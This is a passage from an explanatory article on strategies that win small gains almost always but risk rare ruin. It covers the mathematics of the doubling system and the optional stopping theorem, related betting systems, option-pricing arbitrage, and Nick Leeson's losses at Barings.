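# Strategies that win almost always and occasionally lose everything, and why short track records miss the danger

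## Frequent small gains, rare ruin: the basic quantities

Some strategies win almost every time and, once in a long while, lose everything. The oldest well-known example is the gambler's rule of doubling the stake after every lost bet. The costliest modern example is selling options that work like insurance against a market crash. Machines that learn by trial and error can also settle on such strategies. In each case the player collects many small gains while running a small risk of ruin, and the record shows only the gains until ruin happens. Ruin here means a loss after which the player, fund or machine cannot continue.

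A hypothetical strategy H has a capital of 120 units. Each month it has a 99% chance of gaining 1 unit, which the owner withdraws, and a 1% chance of losing all its capital. The months are independent, so a long run of gains does not change the next month's risk.

H's win rate, the share of months that end in a gain, is 99%. This measure ignores the size of the gains and losses. H's expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 120 = −0.21 units a month. On average, H gains 1 unit a month for 99 months and then loses 120, a net loss of 21 units over 100 months.

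The standard deviation measures how far results lie from their mean and is the square root of the average squared distance. For H it is 12.04, about twelve times the usual gain, and the one bad month accounts for 99% of the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution, negative for one with a long tail of losses, and −9.85 for H.

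Investors often compare funds by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. H's monthly Sharpe ratio is −0.017 if the risk-free rate is zero. All these values come from the true probabilities. Someone who had only a clean record of H, a run of months without the rare loss, would compute a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0 and an infinite Sharpe ratio.

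*Gambler's ruin probability* (Katriel, 2012) defines ruin as the point at which a gambler must stop because the remaining wealth cannot cover the largest possible loss from a single game. By this definition, H has a 1% chance of ruin in any month, 11% within a year and 70% within ten years.

### The break-even loss probability

Whether a strategy like H makes money on average depends on how likely the rare loss is, compared with what the gains can pay for. Let g be the usual gain, L the rare loss and p the probability of the loss. The expected value is (1 − p)g − pL, or g − p(g + L). It is zero when

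p* = g/(g + L).

H breaks even when the probability of a ruinous month is 1/121, or 0.83%. The actual probability is 1%, so H loses money on average. If the probability were 0.5%, the expected value would be 0.995 − 0.60 = +0.395 units a month, although the win rate would rise only from 99% to 99.5%.

The formula uses a single known number for the loss, L. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an options trader turned writer on risk, argues in an essay for Edge that outside casinos and lotteries, people almost never face a single probability with a single known payoff. When the loss can vary, L must be the average loss when the bad event happens, which can be much larger than the smallest loss that counts as the bad event.

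Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, calculates how far the average loss beyond a remote threshold exceeds that threshold. Under a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal, the average is close to the threshold. Under a fat-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding a level K falls in proportion to K^(−α) (with α above 1), the average approaches α/(α − 1) times the threshold, and this multiple does not shrink as the threshold moves further out. At α = 1.16, which corresponds to the old observation that 20% of people owned 80% of the land, the multiple is above 7.

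Suppose H's rare loss were at least 120 units and followed that tail, as it might for a trader who can end up owing more than the account holds. The average loss would be 870 units, and the break-even probability would be 1/871, or 0.11%. A trader who knew the exact probability of a bad month but assumed the loss was always 120 units would set the break-even probability seven times too high.

### A strategy that looks worse

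For comparison, strategy S has the same capital of 120, and its monthly results follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2.

| | H | S |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 99% | 60% |
| Median month | +1 | +0.5 |
| Expected month | −0.21 | +0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 12.04 | 2 |
| Skewness | −9.85 | 0 |
| Sharpe ratio, monthly | −0.017 | 0.25 |
| Chance of ruin in a month | 1% | practically 0 |

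S loses money in four months of ten, and loses more than 2 units in about one month of ten. H beats it in 59% of months. Over a full year, the probability that H finishes ahead rises to 72%, because S earns 6 units in an average year while H earns exactly 12 if it survives. The probability that H is ahead falls to 53% after five years and 30% after ten, which is almost exactly the probability that H has survived that long.

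To lose its capital in one month, S would need a result sixty standard deviations below its mean. This is extremely unlikely because S has normally distributed returns by construction. A real strategy with the same monthly numbers might have a different distribution, so its risk of ruin could be higher.

### How often against how much

Taleb made the general point in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) with a trading-floor story, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Nassim Taleb* reprints. He told a meeting that the market had about a 70% chance of rising over the next week. A colleague pointed out that he had just bet heavily on a fall. Taleb saw no contradiction, because a fall could be large. In his example, the average rise is 1% and the average fall is 10%, so the expected move is 0.7% − 3.0% = −2.3%. With those sizes, a bet on the rise breaks even only if the chance of a fall is 1/11, about 9%, and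 here it is 30%.

H. Wealest's *Asymmetric Outcomes* retells another of the book's bets, which gives the player 999 chances in 1,000 of winning $1 and one chance of losing $10,000. The player wins 99.9% of the time but loses about $9 per bet on average, because the chance of the loss is ten times the break-even value.

A win rate does not show whether a strategy's expected value is positive unless the sizes of the gains and losses are also known. With payoffs as lopsided as H's, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point in the win rate can determine whether the strategy makes or loses money. Taleb concludes that the frequency of profit is "irrelevant". Taken literally, that is an overstatement, because the expected value depends on p as well as L, and halving p made H profitable.

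Taleb later applied the argument to forecasting with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish "binaries", which have a yes/no payoff, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies. They argue that most real-world exposures are vanilla, and that these are sensitive to extreme events and model errors that have little effect on binaries. A forecaster can therefore score well on yes/no questions and still lose money on the positions that the forecasts were meant to guide.

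Taleb gives the example of a position that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's price move in standard deviations, so it gains on quiet days and loses on violent ones. Its holder forecasts that the average daily move over a week will be below 1. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the position earns 2 in total. In another, six days bring no movement and the seventh a move of 5, so the position gains 1 six times and then loses 24, for a total of −18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the forecast is right both times. The losing week has the higher win rate, with six gaining days out of seven compared with two in the profitable week, when the other five days break even.

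H is a binary in this sense because it has two fixed outcomes. Its owner needs only a good yes/no forecast of the bad month, provided the loss never exceeds 120.

### Bad odds, oversized bets and visible swings

H has a negative expected value and a hidden ruin tail, meaning a small probability of a ruin that has not yet occurred in the record. Betting less on H only slows the owner's losses. People often confuse this combination with two other situations that call for a different response.

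Suppose the chance of the bad month is 0.5%, so that H earns 0.395 units a month on average. The tail is still there, and what happens to the owner now depends on the size of the bet:

- An owner who withdraws every gain and leaves the 120 units at risk will eventually lose them, with certainty, but will have taken out 199 units on average by then.
- An owner who keeps the gains as a reserve, and never risks more than 120 units at once, goes broke with probability 60% over an unlimited run. A loss in the first 120 months still ends everything. A later one need not.
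- An owner who reinvests the gains and stakes the whole capital every month has an expected wealth that grows by 0.33% a month, and a chance of having any wealth at all that shrinks towards zero. A few very rich survivors hold up the average.

Taleb argues that measuring the static performance of an agent who is certain to go bust is meaningless. That is right about the owner who reinvests everything, but it seems too strong for the one who withdraws the gains and comes out 79 units ahead on average, even though ruin is certain.

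Researchers disagree about whether sellers of financial insurance face the original H or this better version. According to *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets*, a survey author's reply in a journal debate, most researchers believe that investors like insurance and positive skewness and so overpay for them, which would give sellers a positive expected value. Taleb instead believes that investors prefer negative skewness and that many options are too cheap.

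At six times its original size, S has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 12, almost exactly the standard deviation of H, so the two strategies can't be distinguished by standard deviation alone. The large swings in the scaled-up S are easy to see, however. It loses more than 10 units in about one month of seven, so the chance of at least one such month in the first year is more than 80%. It can also lose the full 120 units, though the chance stays below 1% if its gains are retained. An investor who finds the swings too large will learn this early, usually while plenty of capital is left, and can reduce the size.

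### Unequal payoffs and the chance of ruin

In the classical ruin problem, wins and losses are equal in size. In an example from *Paradox*, a University of Pittsburgh course page, a gambler starts with $50 and bets $1 at a time at even odds until the money has doubled or run out. For a fair game like this, Evans (2024), in *Probability and Stochastic Processes II*, gives the chance of ruin as (c − a)/c, where a is the starting fortune and c the target, which is one half when a is $50 and c is $100.

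In *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk*, Whelan (2025) examines how unequal payoffs affect the chance of ruin. His investor starts with 100 units and in each round either loses 1 or gains K, stopping at zero or on reaching 300. As K rises, Whelan lowers the probability of a win to keep the expected profit at 1% of the stake. The chance of ruin is 13% when K = 1, 34% when K = 2 and 64% when K = 20. With no edge it would be about 67%, so at K = 20 the 1% edge barely reduces the risk.

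The cause is variance, which is about 1 per round at even payoffs and about 20 at 20 to 1. Wealth swings so widely that it hits zero or the target before the small average profit builds up. When the odds are against the investor, the same swings help. At an expected loss of 1% per round, the chance of ruin falls from 98% with K = 1 to 71% with K = 20, because a lucky win sometimes carries the investor to the target before the average loss builds up.

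These games are the reverse of H, with frequent small losses and rare large gains. Variance doesn't depend on whether the rare large payoffs are gains or losses, so lopsided payoffs should also raise the chance of ruin in a favourable game where gains are frequent and losses rare, at least while one loss takes only a small part of the capital. H falls outside that range because one loss takes everything. But the two kinds of game look very different to the player. At 20 to 1, Whelan's investor loses 95% of rounds and can hardly miss the risk. If the payoffs are reversed and the edge stays the same, the player wins 95% of rounds and has a better than even chance of seeing no loss in the first twelve.

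In a favourable game, the remedy is a smaller stake. The Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, stakes a share of wealth equal to the edge divided by the odds. With a 1% edge, that share is 1% at even payoffs but only 0.05% at 20 to 1. Whelan's investor, who starts by staking 1% in every version, therefore bets twenty times too much in the most lopsided one. For the version of H with a 0.5% chance of loss, the rule puts 39.5% of the capital at risk, and the capital grows by about 0.9% a year. H as first described has a negative edge, so its Kelly stake is zero.

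## Doubling the stake after each loss, with finite capital

A gambler can build a strategy similar to the invented Strategy H from ordinary even-money bets. She stakes 1 unit, doubles the stake after every loss and stops at the first win. After n straight losses, she is down 2^n − 1 units, so winning the next bet, at a stake of 2^n, leaves her exactly 1 unit ahead. Gamblers call this rule the martingale, but that word also has a mathematical meaning, so "doubling system" is clearer.

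### One cycle with 1,023 units

Suppose the player has 1,023 units, enough to cover ten losses in a row, since 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. A cycle runs from the first stake to the first win or the tenth loss. The player sets aside each unit she wins, so every cycle starts with the same capital.

In a fair game she loses ten times running with probability 1/1024. The expected value of a cycle is

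(1023/1024) × 1 − (1/1024) × 1,023 = 0.

The chance of ruin in each cycle is exactly the chance at which the gambler breaks even on average. She wins 99.9% of cycles and has about a 91% chance of completing 100 cycles without being ruined.

A European roulette wheel has 18 red numbers, 18 black numbers and a green zero. A bet on red loses with probability 19/37, and the casino keeps an average of 1/37, or 2.7%, of every stake. Ten losses in a row now have probability (19/37)^10, or about one in 784. On average, the player wins 783 units before the cycle that costs her 1,023, so she loses an average of 0.31 units per cycle. The chance of completing 100 cycles without ten straight losses falls only to 88%.

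The same figure follows from the amount she bets. The nth stake is 2^(n−1), and she reaches it with probability (19/37)^(n−1). Her expected total stake over a cycle is therefore the sum of (38/37)^(n−1) for n from 1 to 10, about 11.3 units. Multiplying this by the house edge of 1/37 gives an expected loss of about 0.31 units.

In *The martingale index*, Dimitrov and Shafer (2025) give the expected gain per cycle as 1 − (1 + α)^N, where α is the house edge and N is the number of losses the player can cover. On an American wheel, whose two zeros give an edge of 2/38, she is ruined about once in 613 cycles and loses 0.67 units per cycle on average. The formula also implies that a richer player does worse on average. With 1,048,575 units, enough for twenty losses, she is ruined at European roulette about once in 615,000 cycles, but her expected loss per cycle rises from 0.31 to 0.70 units. This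 is because the extra capital lets her make larger bets, all of which are unfavourable.

### Unlimited credit and the optional stopping theorem

With unlimited credit and time, the doubling system seems to beat a fair game. The player eventually wins with probability 1, and the first win always leaves them 1 unit ahead. The optional stopping theorem, which Joseph Doob proved, shows that a player needs both unlimited credit and unlimited time to have a positive expected profit in a fair game.

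Let X_n be her wealth after n bets in a fair game. This process is a martingale in the mathematical sense, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. Let T be a stopping time, a rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. In the version that LaLonde (2013) proves in *The Martingale Stopping Theorem*, the expected wealth on stopping, E(X_T), equals the starting wealth E(X_0) if any one of these conditions holds:

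- T never exceeds some fixed number N.
- T is finite with probability 1, and the wealth always stays between −K and K for some fixed K.
- T has a finite expected value, and no single bet changes the wealth by more than some fixed K.

The first case has a short proof. Let φ_n be 1 if the player is still in the game for bet n and 0 if she has stopped. Then

X_T = X_0 + φ_1(X_1 − X_0) + … + φ_N(X_N − X_(N−1)).

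She knows φ_n before bet n, and the change X_n − X_(n−1) averages zero whatever happened before. Every term after X_0 therefore averages zero, so E(X_T) = E(X_0).

For the second case, suppose the player stops at T or after n bets, whichever comes sooner. Her expected wealth is then E(X_0), by the first case. Her actual wealth can differ from what she would have by waiting until T only if T is later than n, and then by at most 2K. The two expectations therefore differ by at most 2K × P(T > n), which shrinks to zero as n grows.

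A doubling player with unlimited credit meets none of the three conditions. A losing run can last any number of bets, so T has no upper limit. Her wealth after n losses is −(2^n − 1), which has no lower limit. She meets half of the third condition, because a cycle in a fair game takes two bets on average, but her stakes have no upper limit.

After n bets she is still losing with probability 1/2^n, and her debt is then 2^n − 1. Her expected wealth at that moment, counting from zero, is

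(1 − 1/2^n) × 1 − (1/2^n) × (2^n − 1) = 0.

This holds for every n. The probability of the losing run shrinks towards zero, but the debt grows just as fast, so the run always takes almost 1 unit off the average. Only a player who can wait forever for a win avoids this loss. In his lecture notes *Martingales II*, Polyanskiy replaces the three conditions with a more general one, uniform integrability, which rules out cases like this, where an event's probability shrinks towards zero but its contribution to the expected value does not.

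Although the debt before the win is always finite, its average is infinite. The player first wins on bet n + 1 with probability 1/2^(n+1), after a debt of 2^n − 1. The average debt is the sum, over all n, of the debt multiplied by its probability. These products approach one half as n grows, so their sum is infinite.

Another apparently certain method is to bet 1 unit each time and stop when first 1 unit ahead. The lecture notes *Stochastic Processes in Discrete Time* use it to show that the theorem needs its conditions. The stakes are bounded but the expected waiting time is infinite, so the other half of the third condition fails. The method also depends on the game being fair. At European roulette, a player with constant stakes and unlimited credit has only an 18/19 chance of ever getting ahead, because she loses money on average with each bet. A doubling player with unlimited credit is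 still certain to succeed, because she needs only one win.

### What a bankroll or a table limit changes

With a bankroll of 1,023 units, the cycle ends after at most ten bets. That satisfies the first condition, so the expected gain in a fair game is zero. The same is true of any finite bankroll. LaLonde quotes an informal version by Peter Doyle and Laurie Snell, in which a fair game stays fair if the amount of money in the world is finite and the player must stop on winning it all or owing that much.

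Casinos also cap the size of a single bet. According to Dimitrov and Shafer, the cap was typically at most 100 times the minimum bet in the early 19th century and at most 1,000 times in the late 20th. Under the older limit, a player who starts at the minimum can make seven bets, the last of 64 units. At European roulette she loses all seven, a total of 127 units, about once in 106 cycles. Under the later limit she can make ten bets, since the tenth is 512 units and the eleventh would be 1,024. Dimitrov and Shafer compare the limit of 1,000 with the total loss of 1,023, but the limit applies to each stake separately, so they place the obstacle one step too early.

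A table limit bounds the stakes, but the third condition also requires a finite expected playing time. A player with unlimited credit could reach the limit and keep betting the maximum until she recovered her losses. In a fair game she would eventually recover them, but the expected wait is infinite. Any plan that ends within a fixed number of bets, even a million, has an expected gain of zero.

### Ways to double the money

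Suppose the player wants to turn her 1,023 units into 2,046 at European roulette. She could complete 1,023 successful doubling cycles in a row, which would take about 2,100 spins. She could instead bet everything on red once, or bet the same amount on each spin until she reached the target or had nothing left.

| Method | Chance of doubling the money | Average total staked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
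| One bet of 1,023 | 48.6% | 1,023 | 28 |
| Equal bets of 341 | 46.0% | 3,060 | 83 |
| Equal bets of 93 | 35.6% | 10,900 | 296 |
| 1,023 doubling cycles, stopping at the first failure | 27.1% | 6,460 | 175 |
| Equal bets of 1 | about 1 in 10^24 | 37,900 | 1,023 |

A doubling player who fails still has the units she won earlier, about 400 on average, so she loses less on average than the player who makes bets of 93, even though she is less likely to reach the target. If she staked those winnings as boldly as possible in a last attempt, her overall chance of reaching the target would rise to about 41%, still below that of the single bet.

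For a player who stops only at zero or at the target, the expected total stake determines the chance of success. Her expected final wealth is 2,046 times that chance, and it must equal 1,023 minus 1/37 of the expected total stake. The best strategy is therefore the one with the smallest expected total stake. A single bet of 1,023 stakes each unit once. If she bets 1 unit at a time, she stakes the same money dozens of times and loses nearly all of it to the house edge.

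In a 1965 book, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play in an unfavourable even-money game with a fixed target. Bold play means staking everything or the amount still needed, whichever is smaller. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, breaks the argument into steps. Let V(x) be the bold player's chance of success with fortune x, let p be the chance of winning a bet and let q = 1 − p. If she departs from bold play for a single bet of size y and then returns to it, her chance is

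pV(x + y) + qV(x − y).

Suppose this never exceeds V(x). Then, whatever strategy a gambler follows, the value of V at her current fortune cannot rise on average from one bet to the next. At the end, V is 1 if she has reached the target and 0 if she is ruined, so its average is her chance of success, which therefore cannot exceed V at the start.

The remaining step is to check the inequality for every fortune and every bet. Siegrist does this by writing fortunes as binary fractions of the target, because bold play either doubles a fortune below half the target or loses all of it. In the roulette example, a player who first stakes half of her 1,023 units and then plays boldly succeeds with probability 48.0%, compared with 48.6% if she stakes them all at once.

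Bold play is not the only optimal strategy. A player with five-eighths of her target can stake three-eighths of it, as bold play requires, or stake one-eighth and play boldly afterwards, and her chance is 60.8% either way. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* confirms that under a house limit on stakes, betting as boldly as allowed is still optimal if the limit is the target divided by a whole number, but it gives other limits at which this is not necessarily best. The equal bets in the table meet the whole-number condition, since 341 is a sixth of 2,046, so a player who may not stake more than 341 cannot improve on 46.0%.

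Siegrist shows, however, that in a favourable game with a minimum bet of 1 unit, betting the minimum every time gives the best chance of reaching the target, because repeated play favours the player. Bold play is the best way to reach a fixed sum through unfavourable bets, but someone who only wants to keep as much money as possible on average should not make those bets at all.

### The word and its history

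Doubling the stake to recover losses is much older than roulette. Bell (2016), in *Early instances of the martingale*, finds it in a 13th-century French comic tale in which Satan leaves a minstrel to guard the souls in hell. Saint Peter arrives with dice and gold, persuades the minstrel to double the number of souls at stake each time in order to get even, and wins them all.

The origin of the word "martingale" is uncertain. *The Origins of the Word “Martingale”* (Mansuy, 2009) considers a Provençal expression, *jouga a la martegalo*, which meant to play in an absurd way and referred to the people of Martigues, a town near Marseille with a reputation for naivety. By 1750 a dictionary by the abbé Prévost described doubling after each loss at faro, a card game, as a way to leave with a sure profit. The French Academy's 1762 dictionary defined the martingale as always staking everything lost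 so far, so that a win would only recover the losses.

In his memoirs, which Bell quotes, Casanova recorded the usual pattern of frequent wins followed by heavy losses. He doubled his stakes at the casino in Venice and won three or four times a day for the rest of the carnival. He never lost six cards in a row, which he says would have left him out of funds. At even odds, six losses in a row occur on average once in 64 cycles, or about every 16 to 21 days at his rate of play. He later lost very large sums with the same system and sold his lover's diamonds.

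Long before Doob's theorem, in a tract of about 1830, John Lubbock and John Drinkwater wrote that lasting success required "an immense capital" and "an unlimited permission of staking". These requirements correspond to the limits on wealth and stakes in the theorem's second and third conditions. Jean Ville took the word "martingale" from gamblers and introduced it to mathematics in his 1939 thesis. According to Mansuy, Doob adopted it after reviewing the thesis.

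### Slower versions of the same bet

The danger of plain doubling is obvious, because the stake can reach 64 or 128 units after a short run of losses. Other systems raise the stakes more slowly. Henry Labouchère, a 19th-century English journalist and politician, used one that he attributed to the mathematician Condorcet. Downton (1982) describes it in *Rational Roulette*. The player writes down a line of numbers, often 1, 2, 3, 4, and stakes the sum of the first and last, here 5. After a win she crosses out both numbers. After a loss she writes the amount lost at the right-hand end of the line. When she has crossed out every number, she has won the sum of the original line, here 10.

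Each win removes two numbers and each loss adds only one, so the line tends to shrink as long as she wins more than a third of her bets. Downton's results imply that a line of four numbers takes about 9.4 bets on average to complete on a single-zero wheel. But the remaining numbers can become very large. Han and Wang (2018), in *Expectation of the Largest bet size in Labouchere System*, proved that the largest bet has an infinite expected value whenever the chance of winning is one half or less. With unlimited credit, the Labouchère player therefore has a finite expected number of bets but no upper limit on the stakes, just like the doubling player.

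Some gamblers reverse the system, adding to the line after a win and crossing out after a loss. This produces many small losses and an occasional large gain. Norman Leigh's *Thirteen Against the Bank* (1976) made reverse play famous, and *Long-Term Behavior of Casino Games* (2025) examines how likely his story of an 800,000-franc win is. Downton doubts that one version, in which Leigh ran two such lines at once on opposite colours, could have been as successful as claimed.

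In the d'Alembert system, the player adds 1 unit to her stake after a loss and subtracts 1 after a win, never going below 1. Dimitrov and Shafer say it was probably the most popular system of the 19th century, but they found no evidence that the mathematician Jean Le Rond d'Alembert ever used it. They simulated a player who stops when she is 2 units ahead or after 50 bets, in a game with a 1% house edge. She finished ahead in about 97% of trials, so the chance that her first five attempts all succeed is about 86%.

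Casino promoters also told players that wins and losses must eventually even out, and that the d'Alembert player would then be ahead by the number of her wins. Wins and losses are certain to even out only in a fair game with unlimited time. If the player loses her first bet at European roulette, there is a 1 in 19 chance that her wins will never catch up with her losses, even if she plays forever.

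### Same expected loss, different distribution

All these systems set each stake according to the results so far. As in the proof of the stopping theorem, this cannot improve the expected result, because the player must fix her stake before the spin. Each bet therefore has an expected loss of 1/37 of its stake, and the expected total loss is 1/37 of the expected total stake, whatever the rule. The system can change how much she bets and how the results are spread around the average.

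Over a doubling cycle, a player with 1,023 units stakes a total of 11.3 units on average. The player could instead bet 11.3 units on red, or on a single number, which pays 35 to 1.

| Bet | Chance of a gain | Gain | Loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling cycle | 99.87% | 1 | 1,023 | −0.31 |
| 11.3 units on red | 48.6% | 11.3 | 11.3 | −0.31 |
| 11.3 units on one number | 2.7% | 396 | 11.3 | −0.31 |

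In a book of 1805, which Bell quotes, Condorcet wrote that a player who keeps raising the stake trades a small chance of winning a lot with a modest stake for a very large chance of winning a little while risking a large one. Downton suggests that this suits the way gamblers judge themselves. If they care most about not losing over a short period, a system that makes this more likely will look successful, even though it makes the losses heavier when they come.

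The way a player calculates her return can make the system look better still. Dimitrov and Shafer consider a player who divides her gain G in each cycle by K, the capital she had to put on the table in that cycle, and averages the resulting percentages. Winning the first bet counts as a 100% return on 1 unit. Losing all ten bets counts as a 100% loss on 1,023 units, but has the same weight in the average. At European roulette her expected average return is 59% per cycle, although she loses an average of 0.31 units per cycle. They call the covariance between G and 1/K the martingale index, which measures how much of the apparent return comes from putting in more capital when losing. For this player the index is 77 percentage points, and the house edge reduces that by only 18, to the 59% return.

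## Doubling in financial markets

A doubling player needs unlimited credit and unlimited time to be sure of a profit. The standard theory of option pricing removes the need for unlimited time because it assumes that traders can buy and sell continuously, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single day.

### Infinitely many bets in one day

Suppose a trader makes her first bet over half a day, her second over the next quarter, her third over the next eighth, and so on. She makes each bet by buying a stock with borrowed money, and she stops after the first win. If each bet is like a coin toss, the chance that she loses all of them is zero, so she is certain to finish the day with a profit.

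Her positions must grow even faster than a gambler's stakes. The typical move in a stock price is proportional to the square root of the time elapsed, so halving the time divides the move by √2. To double the amount at stake in half the time, she must multiply her position by 2√2, or about 2.8. In a trading day of six and a half hours, the tenth bet lasts 23 seconds and needs a position about 11,600 times as large as the first.

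In 1979, Michael Harrison and David Kreps raised the problem that unlimited doubling poses for the theory of option pricing. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price. The theory sets the option's price equal to the cost of a portfolio of stock and borrowing that ends up with the same value. This works only if arbitrage, a sure profit with no money invested, is impossible. A trader who could double bets without limit could start with no money and still end up with the option's payoff, so the cost of the portfolio would no longer determine the option's price.

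A floor on wealth removes the problem. Option theory uses "risk-neutral" probabilities, which it adjusts so that every asset earns the risk-free rate on average. Take that rate to be zero, let W_0 be the trader's starting wealth and let W_n be her wealth after n trades. For any fixed n, the expected value of W_n is W_0, as in a fair game. Now suppose that her lenders never let her wealth fall below −K. Then W_n + K is never negative, and a standard result about limits, Fatou's lemma, implies that her final wealth W satisfies

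E(W) + K ≤ W_0 + K, and therefore E(W) ≤ W_0.

She cannot make a sure profit, because that would require E(W) to be greater than W_0. The floor prevents one because the debt in a losing run can no longer grow as fast as the run's probability shrinks.

Dybvig and Huang, in *Nonnegative Wealth, Absence of Arbitrage, and Feasible Consumption Plans*, prove that a floor of zero on wealth is enough to rule out all arbitrage in models with such probabilities. They also show that investors subject to this floor can still make every choice they would have made under the more technical restriction that theorists had used before. Heath and Jarrow (1987), in *Arbitrage, Continuous Trading, and Margin Requirements*, show that margin requirements also exclude this kind of arbitrage in the Black–Scholes model, which gives the best-known formula for option prices, and that the formula still holds under two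 further assumptions.

Even without a floor, an investor might not want to double. McDonald (2006) points out in *Notes on Doubling Strategies* that a positive expected value does not make the strategy attractive to someone who dislikes risk, and cites a 1989 article by Omberg on its expected utility. Utility measures how much a person values each level of wealth. A trader with utility −e^(−w/100) for a gain of w units, for example, would just accept an even chance of gaining 96 units or losing 48. In a fair game, she would pay 0.17 units to avoid a doubling cycle of at most five bets, and 333 units to avoid one of at most ten. Each increase in the limit makes the cycle worse for her, although a cycle with no limit would give her 1 unit for certain.

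### Averaging down

Traders usually talk about "averaging down" rather than doubling. Averaging down means buying more of something as its price falls to reduce the average price paid. Suppose a trader buys one contract at 100 and the price falls to 90, one point at a time. She could do nothing, buy one more contract after each one-point fall, or double her total holding after each fall.

| Position at a price of 90 | Contracts held | Average price paid | Rise needed to break even | Loss so far |
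|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought once | 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| One more per point | 11 | 95 | 5 | 55 |
| Doubled per point | 1,024 | 91 | 1 | 1,023 |

The last row shows the doubling system again, with a one-point rise in place of a winning bet. A small recovery wins back all her losses, so the plan looks reasonable at each step, but a fall of only 10% costs her more than 1,000 times what she first risked on a one-point move.

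The rule is simple enough for a retail trading robot, a program that places orders automatically. A customer of a copy-trading service, which repeats another person's trades, could follow the rule without knowing it. A list of completed trades would not reveal the danger, because the trader sells only when she is ahead. Every completed trade is therefore a gain, and the whole loss is in the position that is still open.

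Credit lets a trader continue for longer and can also move the loss to someone else. Chapman and Getzen (2011), in *Bet doubling in gambling and investing*, study gamblers and investors who use credit to survive longer in a losing game and so improve their chances of winning. If the roulette player with 1,023 units owned only 1 of them and had borrowed the rest, without interest, from a lender who could not pursue her for the debt, she would gain 1 unit in 783 cycles out of 784 and lose 1 unit in the other. On average, she would make almost 1 unit per cycle and the lender would lose 1.3. An employee who trades with a bank's money is in a similar position.

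### Nick Leeson at Barings

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. From July 1992 Nick Leeson ran its futures business in Singapore, where he controlled both the trading and its records. A futures contract fixes the price of a later purchase or sale, and the trader has to put up only a fraction of the contract's value, called margin. Leeson's authorised job was to profit from small differences between the Singapore and Osaka prices of futures on the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index. Since he was supposed to match every purchase in one city with a sale in the other, his managers thought the risk was low.

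He was also making large unmatched bets in a secret account numbered 88888. Brown and Steenbeek report in *Doubling* (2001) that he always recovered his losses until October 1993. In July of that year, a rising market turned a £6 million loss into a profit. He wrote in his memoir that he had been increasingly sure "my doubling up and doubling up would pay off". By the end of 1993, the account had lost more than ¥4 billion, about $36 million.

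The Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). According to the summary in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), hidden losses exceeded £200 million at the end of 1994, when the group's recorded capital was about £350 million. The draft accounts for that year showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million.

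Leeson was by then betting that Japanese shares would rise, that Japanese government bonds would fall and that the Nikkei would stay calm. On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, and share prices fell. In early February he briefly recovered everything he had lost since the start of the year, but in the last two weeks of the month all his markets moved against him. The losses reached £827 million by 27 February and £927 million once the positions were closed, and a quarter of the gross total came on a single day. According to the Singapore government's inquiry, cited by Brown and Steenbeek, stopping him at the end of January would have limited the loss to about a quarter of its final size, which Barings could probably have survived.

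Margin requirements should have limited Leeson's losses, but he evaded them by recording false trades at the end of the day and reversing them the next morning. In an example from the Singapore inquiry, a false sale of 26,000 contracts reduces the position on which the exchange charges margin from 57,000 contracts to 5,000. He also persuaded London to send money for supposed client trades, which just before the collapse amounted to twice the group's capital.

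Leeson's good record was also partly false. He altered the prices of transfers between accounts so that the visible ones made money at the expense of account 88888. The unit that included his business reported a 1994 operating profit five times its target. Lord Eatwell told the House of Lords that the inquiry's list of causes began with Leeson's concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings" (Hansard, 1995). A doubling strategy can produce a long run of gains without fraud, but Leeson needed fraud to keep going after his losses had grown.

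### Testing Leeson's trades for doubling

Brown and Steenbeek tested whether Nick Leeson had doubled. They had daily prices and volumes for the relevant contracts from January 1992 into 1995, and more detailed records of individual trades. If a large trader was buying more after each loss, trading volume in Nikkei futures in Singapore should have risen on the day after a fall but not on the day after a rise.

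They measured each day's result by the return on Nikkei futures minus the return on bond futures, since Leeson lost money when shares fell or bonds rose. From November 1994 until the collapse, each percentage point of loss was followed by about 4,400 more contracts the next day. The market averaged about 20,000 contracts a day before the earthquake and 35,000 after it. Gains had no statistically significant effect, and the difference between the responses to losses and gains was statistically significant. They found no sign of doubling in bond futures.

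The result is weaker than it first appears. From July to October 1994 the estimated response to a loss was almost as large, about 4,000 contracts per percentage point, though the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The response to gains changed more in November than the response to losses. Market-wide volume data also don't show who was trading, and the losses explained only about 9% of the variation in volume.

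The analysis of the final month uses Leeson's actual positions, which the Singapore inquiry had published. His net position grew as his losses mounted, a relationship significant at the 1% level. He sold only modest amounts, and did so when he was ahead. Those sales are better evidence of doubling than the correlation is, because a trader who bought steadily in a falling market would also have had positions and losses that rose together, but would not have sold. By the end he held 49% of all open Nikkei contracts in Singapore for March 1995 and 24% of those for June.

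Leeson said he was trying to push the market up, which could in principle make repeated buying rational. Brown and Steenbeek compared prices in Singapore and Osaka every 15 minutes. Singapore's were higher by an average of 0.5 index points from November to the earthquake and 0.7 points from then until the collapse, on an index of roughly 18,000 to 20,000. The gap was still about 0.5 points in the months after he left, so his buying may not have caused even this tiny difference.

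### Doubling patterns in equity funds

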